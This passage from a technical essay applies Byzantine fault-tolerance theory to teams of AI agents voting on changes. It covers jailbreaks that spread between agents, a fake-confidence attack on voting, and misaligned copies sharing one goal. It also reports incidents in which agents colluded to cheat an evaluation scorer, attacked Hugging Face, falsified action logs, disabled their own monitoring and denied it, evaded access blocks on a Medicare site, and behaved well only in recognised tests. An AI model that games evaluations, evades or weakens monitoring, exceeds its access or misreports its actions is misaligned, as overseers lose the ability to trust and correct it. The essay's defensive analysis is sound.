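Fault models usually fix *f* for the whole run, but corruption that spreads can push the number of faulty agents past any fixed limit. Chu describes how one compromised agent in a company's multi-agent system can compromise the whole network, because the agents trust each other. A team of 19 agents can tolerate six Byzantine members, since 19 = 3 × 6 + 1. Suppose an outsider takes over one agent, and in each round every corrupted agent corrupts one more. Two agents are corrupted after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third, which exceeds the team's limit.

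Adding agents delays failure only briefly. The team needs 25 members to tolerate eight corrupted agents, and 49 to tolerate the 16 that a fourth round of doubling would produce. Each further round roughly doubles the required size.

A larger *f* can also require a longer protocol, because a deterministic protocol may need *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case, even with a known delay bound. If the number of corrupted agents doubles every round, one corrupted agent becomes 2^*f* by the start of the last round. That is more than *f* for every *f*, so no choice of *f* is large enough. In a real team, the growth slows once most agents are corrupted.

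This calculation assumes that the models read each other's free text in every round. If ordinary software exchanges and counts one-word votes, the votes can't carry instructions. Corruption can then spread only where a model reads something from a peer, such as a discussion before the vote or a shared file.

*Resilient Consensus for Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Spreading Processes* (2020) formally models a growing number of faults. Its agents have to agree on a number while an infection spreads among them. Healthy agents ignore suspicious values from their neighbours, and the number of values they ignore has to match the current level of infection. The agents also reduce their contacts when infection is high. Both measures depend on knowing roughly how many agents are infected, which is hard to estimate if a jailbroken agent behaves normally until a close vote.

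Wu and colleagues borrow a threshold from the study of epidemics. In the simplest case, it is

*R*₀ = *d* × *q*

where *d* is the number of agents that a corrupted agent contacts before someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that each contact corrupts the recipient. If *R*₀ is below 1, an outbreak in a large population reaches 1/(1 − *R*₀) agents on average, including the first. For example, if a corrupted agent contacts six peers before its operator resets it, and each has a 10 percent chance of following it, *R*₀ is 0.6 and the average outbreak reaches 2.5 agents.

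Keeping *R*₀ below 1 doesn't make a small team safe. Seven agents can tolerate two corrupted members at a time, and an outbreak that eventually dies out can still corrupt more than two at once.

### Faults that move and components that recover

Mobile-fault models limit how many components are faulty at one time but let the set of faulty components change. Up to *f* intruders each occupy one component and may move to another between rounds, so every component may be faulty at some point in the run. A component that an intruder has just left is "cured", meaning that it runs the correct program again but may still hold corrupted data.

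*Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) compares four such models for systems with a known delay bound. The models differ mainly in what a cured component knows and does. The table gives the number of components each model requires and the resulting limits for 7 and 19 agents.

| Movement and behaviour after the intruder leaves | Requirement | Limit for 7 agents | Limit for 19 agents |
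|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders move only with messages, and a cured component knows its state | *n* > 3*f* | 2 | 6 |
| Intruders move freely, and a cured component knows its state and stays silent for a round | *n* > 4*f* | 1 | 4 |
| Intruders move freely, and a cured component unknowingly sends everyone the same corrupted value | *n* > 5*f* | 1 | 3 |
| Intruders move freely, and a cured component unknowingly sends messages that the intruder prepared | *n* > 6*f* | 1 | 3 |

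The last three requirements follow from the weights given earlier for mixed failures: three for a component that can equivocate, two for one that is wrong in the same way to everyone, and one for a silent one. In any round, intruders may occupy *f* components and have just left another *f*, which are called cured. The occupied components add 3*f*, and the cured ones add *f*, 2*f* or 3*f*, depending on which of these three failures they show.

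The first row looks most like a jailbreak, because the corruption travels with messages. But an intruder in these models leaves one component when it enters the next, so intruders never control more than *f* components at once. A jailbroken agent stays jailbroken after it corrupts a peer, so the models describe a spreading jailbreak only if something cleans agents fast enough to keep the number of jailbroken agents from growing.

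Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, extended their replication protocol so that replicas recover periodically, even if nobody has noticed a fault. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one "window of vulnerability", which was 2 to 10 minutes in normal operation.

That would be too slow for the 19 agents. At 25 seconds per round, the number of corrupted agents reaches eight after 75 seconds, before even the shortest window ends. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues note in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* that scheduled recovery works only if it is faster than an assumed upper limit on how quickly faults appear. They add a mechanism that lets correct replicas trigger the recovery of a peer they suspect. This helps against an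 agent that behaves suspiciously, but scheduled recovery is still needed for one that doesn't.

### Whether a reset cleans an agent

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can delete the agent's context, the text its model is working from, and start again from the original instructions. This may take far less time than restoring a server. It also looks like the recovery that mobile-fault models assume, where each component keeps a copy of its correct program in tamper-proof memory.

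Corruption can also survive outside an agent's context. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents lost their context after every meeting, but the ideas persisted because agents had written them into files. Most infected agents saved them in a file that the software loaded into their instructions at each start. These agents passed the ideas on 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for agents that had saved them elsewhere. A reset that reloads such a file restores the corruption.

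A reset agent may also read the same poisoned document or message again, so Wu and colleagues treat it as susceptible rather than immune. If the outsider has copied Agent 6's signing key, the operator has to replace that too, because the outsider can still use the key after a reset.

A reset therefore counts as cleaning only if it discards any unsent messages and restores everything the agent reads at the start from copies that no agent can change. The requirement in the table depends on how the surrounding software handles the reset. If the software detects the reset and keeps the agent silent for a round, *n* > 4*f* is enough. If it lets the agent continue from a corrupted note, *n* must exceed 5*f*. If it also sends messages left over from before the reset, *n* must exceed 6*f*.

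The reset agent also needs a record of the votes it has already cast, or it may cast conflicting ones. Its own copy may be corrupted, so it should recover the record from enough peers that correct reports outnumber false ones.

### Voting by confidence

Some researchers have tried to tolerate more faulty agents by giving confident agents more influence. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The paper reports that this works with six malicious agents out of seven, whereas the classical limit is two.

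The "malicious" agents, however, were only weaker models. In one version of the test, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. All seven tried to answer correctly and reported their confidence honestly. The researchers chose ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one poorly. Even so, in a network where every agent could message every other, 70 percent of the agents' answers to mathematics questions were correct before they exchanged any messages. With six real adversaries, only one answer in seven, or 14 percent, would have been correct.

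A second version did start at 14 percent and reached 100 percent. It used a small classifier, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, to estimate confidence from the models' internal states rather than asking the agents how confident they were. The result shows that the classifier could pick out the one good answer when the other six were honest mistakes.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. It divides Byzantine agents into faulty agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong or unreliable answers and may recover after seeing better ones, and adversarial agents, which don't follow the protocol and may act arbitrarily. By these definitions, Zheng and colleagues tested six faulty agents and no adversarial ones.

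The new test used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, which sent an answer to an unrelated question and always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions in a fully connected network, confidence voting reduced the average accuracy of the seven agents from 69.0 to 14.3 percent. The six honest agents were right on only about one question in six, because under this rule they copied whichever agent claimed the most confidence.

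Lee and colleagues propose that the receiver judge an answer instead of relying on the sender's confidence. Each agent scores its own answer and those of its peers, discards up to three answers that score below its own, and then reconsiders. With this method, average accuracy was 69.5 percent both before and after the exchange. The adversary's wrong answers count towards this figure, so the average could not exceed 86 percent. A majority vote of the seven agents was right on 83.3 percent of the questions, compared with 16.7 percent under confidence voting.

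Receiver scoring also kept accuracy high against three adversaries. Four agents running GPT-5.6-sol could each solve every problem in a set from a mathematics competition. After exchanges with the adversaries, they were right 93 percent of the time with receiver scoring, but only 10 percent with confidence voting. Receiver scoring takes a lot of computation, with seven agents making 91 model calls per question over six rounds. It can also fail if an agent is confidently wrong and gives its better-informed peers low scores.

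The attack with false confidence doesn't show whether the version that reads internal states would work against jailbroken agents. An outsider who controls only Agent 6's inputs can't directly change what the operators' software measures inside the model. But the classifier learned to recognise honest mistakes, and a model that follows an outsider's instructions may show no sign of uncertainty.

### Checkable answers and the one-third bound

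Three adversaries out of seven is more than the classical limit, but the good results don't refute that limit, because the agents were answering questions they could check. If six agents insist that 7 × 8 is 54, the seventh can work out the answer and ignore them. Byzantine agreement also has to work when each agent starts with private information. If Agents 4 and 6 give different accounts of whether Agent 4 voted "approve", Agent 1 can't calculate which account is true.

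The bound also applies to guarantees against every possible behaviour. Beyond it, some strategy makes the protocol fail, but a particular adversary may not use that strategy. Lee and colleagues tested one strategy, repeating irrelevant answers, and measured average accuracy, whereas agreement requires the correct agents to match every time. Four agents that are each right 93 percent of the time may disagree on some questions, or all agree on a wrong answer.

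The randomness in a language model's output doesn't get around the one-third bound either. *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) cites a proof by Karlin and Yao that the bound also holds for randomised protocols. The paper's own protocol exceeds one third by limiting what faulty components can do. By its formula, 19 agents can tolerate eight faulty ones instead of six if each faulty agent can send corrupted messages to only one peer. A jailbroken agent that can write to the whole team doesn't meet that condition.

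Receiver scoring may still help the seven agents reach better verdicts before they vote. But Agent 4's model has to read Agent 6's answer to score it, which gives the outsider a chance to corrupt Agent 4 too. The adversaries in the experiments sent only irrelevant answers, so the results don't show how well scoring would work against text designed to take over the model that reads it.

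## Misaligned agents with objectives of their own

A jailbroken agent serves an outsider, and its operators can restore it by cleaning everything it reads. Suppose instead that nobody has tampered with Agent 6, but training has left it misaligned, with an objective its operators never intended, such as getting changes approved whether or not they are safe. A reset doesn't help, because the objective comes from the model's weights and survives a restart. The recovery schemes for mobile faults all assume that the original program is correct.

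The Byzantine model formally covers misaligned agents already, because it lets faulty components lie, collude and choose the worst possible moment to act. An agent with its own objective does only what serves that objective, so it can't be worse than the worst case the model assumes. A group of seven agents can still tolerate two misaligned ones, or three with signatures and a trusted time limit. It is harder, however, to show that no more than two or three are misaligned.

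### One objective in every copy

If all seven agents run the same model and training gave that model the wrong objective, then every agent is faulty and *f* = *n*. The agreement property then guarantees nothing, because it applies only to correct agents.

The agents don't have to break the protocol to get the change approved. If each agent wants that outcome, each votes "approve" and sends the same signed vote to every peer. They don't need secret messages to coordinate. If the specification only requires agents to report their own verdicts consistently, all seven count as correct.

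The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how uniformly copies of a model behave. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. About 95 percent of the agents ran the same internal research model. They worked in separate sandboxes on many different tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents stuck on them shared the goal of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Of the 533 agents active on their message board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. Some sacrificed their own task to gather information for the others.

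If each of seven copies joined a scheme independently with probability 0.9, no more than two would join only about once in 5,700 cases. That figure should be treated with some caution because the 533 agents had already found the board, and only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used it. But the low overall share is little reassurance when every copy on a team examines the same change at the same time, since a situation that brings out the objective in one copy will probably bring it out in the rest.

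We also can't tell from the incident whether shared training or persuasion led the agents to join, because they read each other's requests first. The copies didn't all behave alike. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that came across the board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to take part.

Using several models limits the damage from any one of them. If no more than two of the seven agents run the same model, a single misaligned model produces at most two Byzantine agents, which the team can tolerate. That requires at least four models, or three if the team can tolerate three Byzantine agents. Using several models doesn't protect against two misaligned models with the same aim. In the Hugging Face incident, the remaining 5 percent of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the same developer, and also took part.

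### Compliance until deviation pays

An agent with its own objective may follow its instructions for as long as that serves the objective. Suppose an engineer estimates a 1 percent chance that Agent 6 is misaligned, and the agent then votes correctly on 100 changes. How much this should lower the estimate depends on how often a misaligned Agent 6 would have voted incorrectly. The table assumes that an aligned agent always votes correctly.

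| A misaligned Agent 6 would deviate on | Its chance of 100 correct votes | Chance that Agent 6 is misaligned, given 100 correct votes |
|---|---|---|
| one change in 10 | 0.003% | 0.00003% |
| one change in 1,000 | 90% | 0.91% |
| only a kind of change that hasn't come up yet | 100% | 1% |

In the last row, the record provides no information at all, however long it gets.

An agent's record can be misleading in this way even if the agent isn't planning anything. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer who had watched the same agents only on the other 700 tasks would probably have seen much less of the behaviour.

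How often a model misbehaves also depends on the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is a real improvement in safety, but it also means that a clean record in one set-up is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another. For example, if an agent deviates in half its runs in one set-up and in one run in 200 in another, an engineer who observes 100 runs in the second set-up has a 61 percent chance of seeing no deviation.

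An agent's log of its own actions may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of this log in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### Tests that the agent recognises

An estimate of coverage assumes that agents behave in tests as they do in service. Suppose Agent 6 recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but deviates at a rate *d* whenever it doesn't recognise a test. The tests then show a rate of only

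(1 − *a*) × *d*

and the engineer has to divide the measured rate by 1 − *a* to recover the true one.

Suppose a test series produces 100 crashes and one deliberate wrong vote. The coverage of the crash model appears to be 100/101, or 0.99, which is about where the crash and Byzantine protocols broke even in the earlier comparison for seven agents. But if the agent recognised 80 percent of the tests and avoided wrong votes in those, and crashes are equally common in tests and in service, there would be five wrong votes for every 100 crashes in service. Coverage would then be 0.95, and the Byzantine protocol would be clearly better.

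Clean trials lose value in the same proportion. If the agent recognises 80 percent of 300 trials, only 60 provide evidence, and the upper limit on the rate of deviation rises from about 1 percent to 5. If it recognises every trial, the trials set no upper limit. The engineer also has to estimate *a*. Counting the tests in which the agent writes that it may be in a test gives only a minimum, because the agent can recognise a test without saying so.

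Awareness of a test doesn't always improve an agent's behaviour, though. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for information about the scorer. The scorer checked only the answers, so the attack gained them nothing. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test may have less reason to do so once deployed, so test awareness can make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

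One alternative is to look for failures in real use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes using models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. The method finds failures that users notice, so it would miss a misaligned agent that votes wrongly without upsetting anyone. Monitoring the agents' actions avoids this problem. AINews reports that an OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and that the most common problems were circumvented restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty.

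### Harm that needs no vote

An agreement protocol protects only the team's decision. To examine the change, Agent 6 needs access to files and perhaps to the live system. It could use that access to copy or delete data while voting honestly and on time. The team would still decide correctly, and the protocol would meet every safety and liveness condition.

Adding agents increases this danger. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of misusing its access, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 6.8 percent for seven agents and 9.6 percent for ten. Going from seven agents to ten lets the team tolerate a third Byzantine voter, but it also gives three more agents access to the system.

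Many of the incidents companies have disclosed involve actions that were not subject to any vote. OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents in September 2026, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six reports under it. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June, according to a later Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

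An agent can cause a breach alone, as one did on an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks on the Medicare statistics service and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for months. A Byzantine protocol would not have helped, because the agent wasn't part of a group that had to reach agreement.

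Agents can also cause trouble without getting past any block. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on their evaluations, which OpenAI classed as misalignment. They used ten other websites in a similar way. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares the posts on these sites to spam, because the agents used comment boards and similar features that were open to them and didn't hack anything. Their instructions forbade them from using these features.

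Published incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because companies choose what to disclose. The collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its new models. That share may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how often its agents misbehave.

### When the intention is unknown

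In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One of the agents then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing routine coding tasks (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working on its task after it should have stopped, but the company had no satisfying explanation.

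The Byzantine model covers both the weakened monitoring and the false denial, regardless of the agent's motive.

The reason an agent deviates matters for choosing *f* and planning tests. An over-persistent agent should deviate mainly when something blocks its task, so an engineer can provoke the behaviour by giving the agent impossible tasks. An agent with a hidden objective deviates when doing so would advance that objective, and the engineer may not know what the objective is.

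The Hugging Face agents fit the first description better, though not completely. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Their tampering mostly targeted the automatic scorer. But they knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers, which went beyond finishing their own work.

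The investigators who reached these conclusions relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there were too many to read by hand, but GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had. A shared objective can therefore be a problem for an investigation as well as for a vote.

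### Coherent pursuit or incoherent error

All of this matters less if AI agents rarely pursue a wrong objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes are all inconsistent.

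Suppose Agent 6 examines the same unsafe change ten times. The table shows the two parts of its error, with a correct "reject" counted as 0 and a wrong "approve" as 1. The last column gives the chance that a majority of seven such agents, answering independently, approves the change.

| Wrong approvals out of 10 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Majority of seven is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
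| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 99.7% |

Voting nearly eliminates the inconsistent mistakes in the first row, but it turns the strong tendency in the last row into near certainty. Hägele and colleagues found the same contrast when they averaged answers. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Bias didn't change, but variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so averaging seven answers would cut it to a seventh.

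Their main experiments covered o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about as accurate.

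In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

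If that is right, most failures of the seven agents will be the kind that voting can reduce. But the experiments used tasks with known right answers, which are needed to measure bias, and weren't designed to find hidden objectives. The researchers also believed that training had rewarded roughly the right behaviour for these tasks. Where training rewards the wrong behaviour, they worry that bias will dominate as models improve.

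After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found signs of this problem. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training had then reinforced this behaviour. The research model was also newer than the models Hägele and colleagues tested, and its agents sometimes ran for days. If long runs only made agents less consistent, hundreds of them would hardly have kept working towards the same goal.

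Their work was still often incoherent in its details. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and one gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". An individual agent can therefore act erratically while the group keeps its aim.

Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. The message board may have provided some of that correction, because agents could check each other's results and take over unfinished work. Some agents began to sign their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name, a problem that Byzantine protocols address. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages.

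## Restricting how an agent can fail

The signatures that some agents used in the Hugging Face incident made it harder for one agent to post as another, though they didn't make any agent more honest. A designer can rule out other kinds of failure too, before deciding how many agents to run. If software blocks an agent's wrong answers, so that the agent sends nothing instead, the team only needs a protocol that tolerates silence. Without a trusted time limit, seven agents can then tolerate three faulty members instead of two.

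### Pairs that fall silent when they disagree

A self-checking pair runs one task on two processors and compares the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the pair stops its output without working out which. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe flight computers of this type in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. Each has a command channel that moves the aircraft's control surfaces and a monitoring channel that checks it. If their results diverge significantly, relays cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft. A healthy computer also transmits a constant signal, which stops when the computer is cut off, so a standby computer can take over almost at once. To the rest of the aircraft, a wrong result therefore looks like a fail-stop failure.

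On the A340-600, four of these computers can control the aircraft's pitch, although one is enough. Three would meet the safety target, and the fourth lets the aircraft take off with one computer out of order.

The comparison can't reveal an error that both halves make. *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* (Kottke and Steininger, 2004) lists common-cause failures among the main weaknesses of pairing a processor with a checker. To guard against them, Airbus runs different software on the two channels and uses two types of computer. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type. Traverse and colleagues cite this as evidence that a second type is worthwhile.

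A pair can also fall silent when neither half is broken. On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 landed at Taipei's Songshan Airport, and its three primary flight computers shut down almost simultaneously. According to the Aviation Safety Network, investigators found that the two channels in each computer were running too far out of step. When the pilot used the pedals at touchdown, the first computer's channels calculated rudder commands that differed by more than the permitted amount, so the computer shut down. The second computer took over and shut down for the same reason, as did the third. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

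The cause of this failure was closer to a timing failure, because the two channels had read the pedals at different moments and the pedals hadn't sent a false message. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) classes it as a case of the Byzantine generals problem because the channels read different input values. Identical standby computers gave no protection, because the same false alarm silenced all of them.

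### An approximate fail-stop processor

A pair can detect one failure. Schlichting and Schneider published a design in 1983 that behaves like a fail-stop processor despite a chosen number of failures, *k*, and Schneider published a cheaper one a year later. The cheaper design runs *k* + 1 copies of the program on separate processors. Another 2*k* + 1 processors each hold a copy of the stable storage, the part of the memory that other machines can read. A faulty program can only affect other machines through this storage, so the design checks everything there:

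1. Each copy of the program sends its write request to all the storage processors. It uses a signed Byzantine agreement protocol, so that all working storage processors receive the same request.
2. Each storage processor waits until all requests made at that moment must have arrived.
3. If it has received one request from each of the *k* + 1 copies and they are all identical, it carries out the write.
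4. Otherwise, it sets a variable called *failed* to true, refuses all further writes and tells the copies of the program to halt.
5. Another machine that wants to read the storage asks all the storage processors and accepts a value that at least *k* + 1 of them report. It reads *failed* in the same way to find out whether the machine has halted.

The program needs only *k* + 1 copies because at least one of them is correct, and its request will differ from any wrong one. The storage needs more copies because it must keep supplying the right data after *k* failures, so the correct copies must form a majority.

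This design still needs Byzantine agreement for every write to storage. It also assumes synchronised clocks and a known limit on message delay, so it doesn't help a designer who can't rely on any time limit.

The number of processors depends on how much work there is. Suppose an application needs *N* processors when nothing fails, and one processor can hold the storage for *S* fail-stop machines. Schneider puts the total at

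(*N* + *k*)(*k* + 1) + ⌈(*N* + *k*)/*S*⌉(2*k* + 1)

compared with *N*(2*k* + 1) for running every program on 2*k* + 1 processors and voting on the outputs. If *k* = 1 and three processors can hold all the storage, an application that needs one processor takes seven under the fail-stop design and three with voting. The two designs are equal at *N* = 5, with 15 processors each. At *N* = 20, the fail-stop design needs 45 and voting needs 60.

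Voting also hides a failure immediately, whereas a halted machine's work has to move to another machine, which takes time. In Schneider's design, a disagreement halts all *k* + 1 processors, though most are probably healthy. He suggests running diagnostics on them and reusing those that pass. He calls the design "perhaps too expensive for all but the most demanding applications".

### One machine that does everything twice

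In July 2008, single-bit errors in a few messages spread through Amazon's S3 storage service and caused an eight-hour outage. *Practical Hardening of Crash-Tolerant Systems* (Correia, Gómez Ferro and colleagues) cites this outage as a reason to protect against corrupted data, and proposes a method that needs no extra machines. A process keeps two copies of its data and handles every message twice, once with each copy. It writes its reply from the first copy and calculates the reply's check code from the second. If a fault has corrupted one copy, the code doesn't match the reply, and the receiver discards the reply. Further checks catch faults that make the program skip or repeat a step.

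A corrupted process therefore either crashes or appears to lose messages, so 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough. The method reduced the throughput of a version of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, by about 17 percent. It achieved up to 70 percent more throughput than PBFT when used with Paxos, a widely used crash-tolerant protocol.

The method assumes that at most one fault occurs while the process handles a message, and that a fault never leaves the same wrong value in both copies. A software bug breaks the second assumption because the program makes the same mistake twice. Correia and colleagues leave bugs and intrusions to other defences. Similarly, the method could catch a hardware error that flips Agent 4's verdict, but not a flaw that Agent 4's model misses both times.

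### Limiting how wrong a result can be

A designer can check whether a result is plausible instead of repeating the calculation. In *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, Prata, Rela and colleagues call a system fail-bounded if it produces a correct result, stops, or produces a wrong result whose error stays within a limit. Checks on the output set the limit, and the system has to guarantee that they run. If the limit is zero, the system can fail only by stopping. If there is no limit, it can produce any wrong result, as in a Byzantine failure.

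They tested this on a program that multiplied two 200-by-200 matrices. The check adds an extra row and column of sums to the matrices. After the multiplication, the extra row and column of the result should still equal the sums of the other rows and columns. In each run, they flipped one random bit in the machine.

| Version of the program | Runs | Wrong result beyond the tolerance | Wrong result within the tolerance |
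|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,809 | 25.9% | 4.6% |
| Check on the sums | 8,645 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Check on the sums, with the check itself protected | 9,768 | 0% | 1.5% |

The large errors that got past the simple check had two main causes. Some faults corrupted the data before the program calculated the sums or after it verified them. Others made the program skip the check and output the result.

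Prata and colleagues closed the first gap with a code that travels with the data to the reader. They closed the second by running the check twice and adding a "magic number" to the output in two parts, one after each successful run. If the number is wrong, the check didn't run properly and the reader discards the result. No large error got through in 9,768 runs, which puts the true rate below 0.05 percent with 99 percent confidence.

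Small errors still passed the check, which has to allow some difference because computers round their results. Such errors are acceptable for a furnace controller, which can correct a slightly wrong setting at the next reading. The check doesn't help with a choice between "approve" and "reject", where no error is small, but this kind of check could help with an agent's numerical estimates. If software discards any estimate of downtime above 60 minutes, a faulty agent can't report 500 minutes, though it can still wrongly report 59.

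### Translating the protocol

A designer can also translate a protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates worse failures, without changing the components. Neiger and Toueg developed such translations for omission and Byzantine failures. Their method for omissions replaces each round with two, so a protocol with three 25-second rounds would take 150 seconds instead of 75.

In *Distributed Programming for Dummies*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues avoid doubling the rounds by using each round to simulate several rounds of the original protocol. Their translation adds a number of rounds that depends on the failures but not on the length of the protocol, so it suits long runs best. It also gives the programmer a simpler model than ordinary crashes, because a message from a faulty process reaches either everyone or no one.

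Translations can tolerate more faulty components by taking more time. Bazzi and Neiger (1993), in *Simplifying Fault-Tolerance*, developed one series of translations for general omissions and another for Byzantine failures. They proved that no translation in either series can be made faster without requiring more correct processors, or made to work with fewer correct processors without becoming slower.

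These translations assume a known delay bound. *Transforming Asynchronous Systems with Crash-Stop Failures and Failure Detectors* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2007) uses a three-way handshake for asynchronous systems. When Agent 3 sends Agent 6 its verdict, Agent 6 replies and Agent 3 confirms. Agent 6's protocol receives the verdict only after that confirmation. If Agent 3 can send but not receive, it never gets the reply, so the protocol never receives its verdict and Agent 3 looks like a crashed agent.

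When two agents can't reach each other directly, their peers relay the messages. According to Delporte-Gallet and colleagues' 2006 work on omissions, a simple relay needs 2*n* − 1 messages for each original one, or 13 for seven agents. The handshake method covers only tasks that place no conditions on disconnected agents, so it doesn't provide uniform agreement.

A translation reduces the design work but not the number of agents required, because the earlier limits still apply to the translated protocol. It also can't correct a false verdict from an agent that otherwise follows the protocol.

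### Modules that a hostile host can't alter

Special hardware can reduce the number of agents required. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues give each party a tamper-proof security module, such as a smart card, that runs the agreement protocol. The modules encrypt and authenticate the messages they exchange, so a hostile host can't read or change the messages it carries for its module. The host can only drop them or destroy the module, which limits the failures that affect the other modules to omissions and crashes.

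The modules can then agree as long as a majority are correct and a failure detector eventually gives them a common leader. The protocol doesn't rely on a known time limit, so it suits smart cards, which depend on their host for power and can't measure time reliably. *Distributed Protocols Robust Against Malicious Attacks* (Penso, 2008) applies the same idea to electronic commerce, where the hosts have strong incentives to cheat.

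Each of the seven agents could have a module that holds its signing key and runs the voting protocol, while the language model runs on the host. The module would accept one verdict per change and send it to every peer. An outsider who took over Agent 6 could then not make it equivocate or misreport Agent 4's vote. The team could tolerate three compromised agents instead of two, without relying on a time limit.

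Agent 6 could still give its own module a false verdict, which the module would sign and deliver correctly. Running the whole model inside the module would stop the host from changing the model, but a jailbroken or misaligned model could still produce false verdicts.

### Checks around an AI agent

Most teams of agents don't have security modules, but ordinary software can restrict failures too. The table lists five measures for the seven agents.

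| Measure | What it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | timing failures, which become omissions | a wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Format check | unreadable answers, which become omissions | a readable answer that is wrong |
| Tests of the output | some wrong answers, which become omissions | errors that the tests don't cover |
| Narrow permissions | actions that the task doesn't require | misuse of the access that it does require |
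| Signed log of votes | equivocation, if peers count only logged votes | the same lie to everyone |

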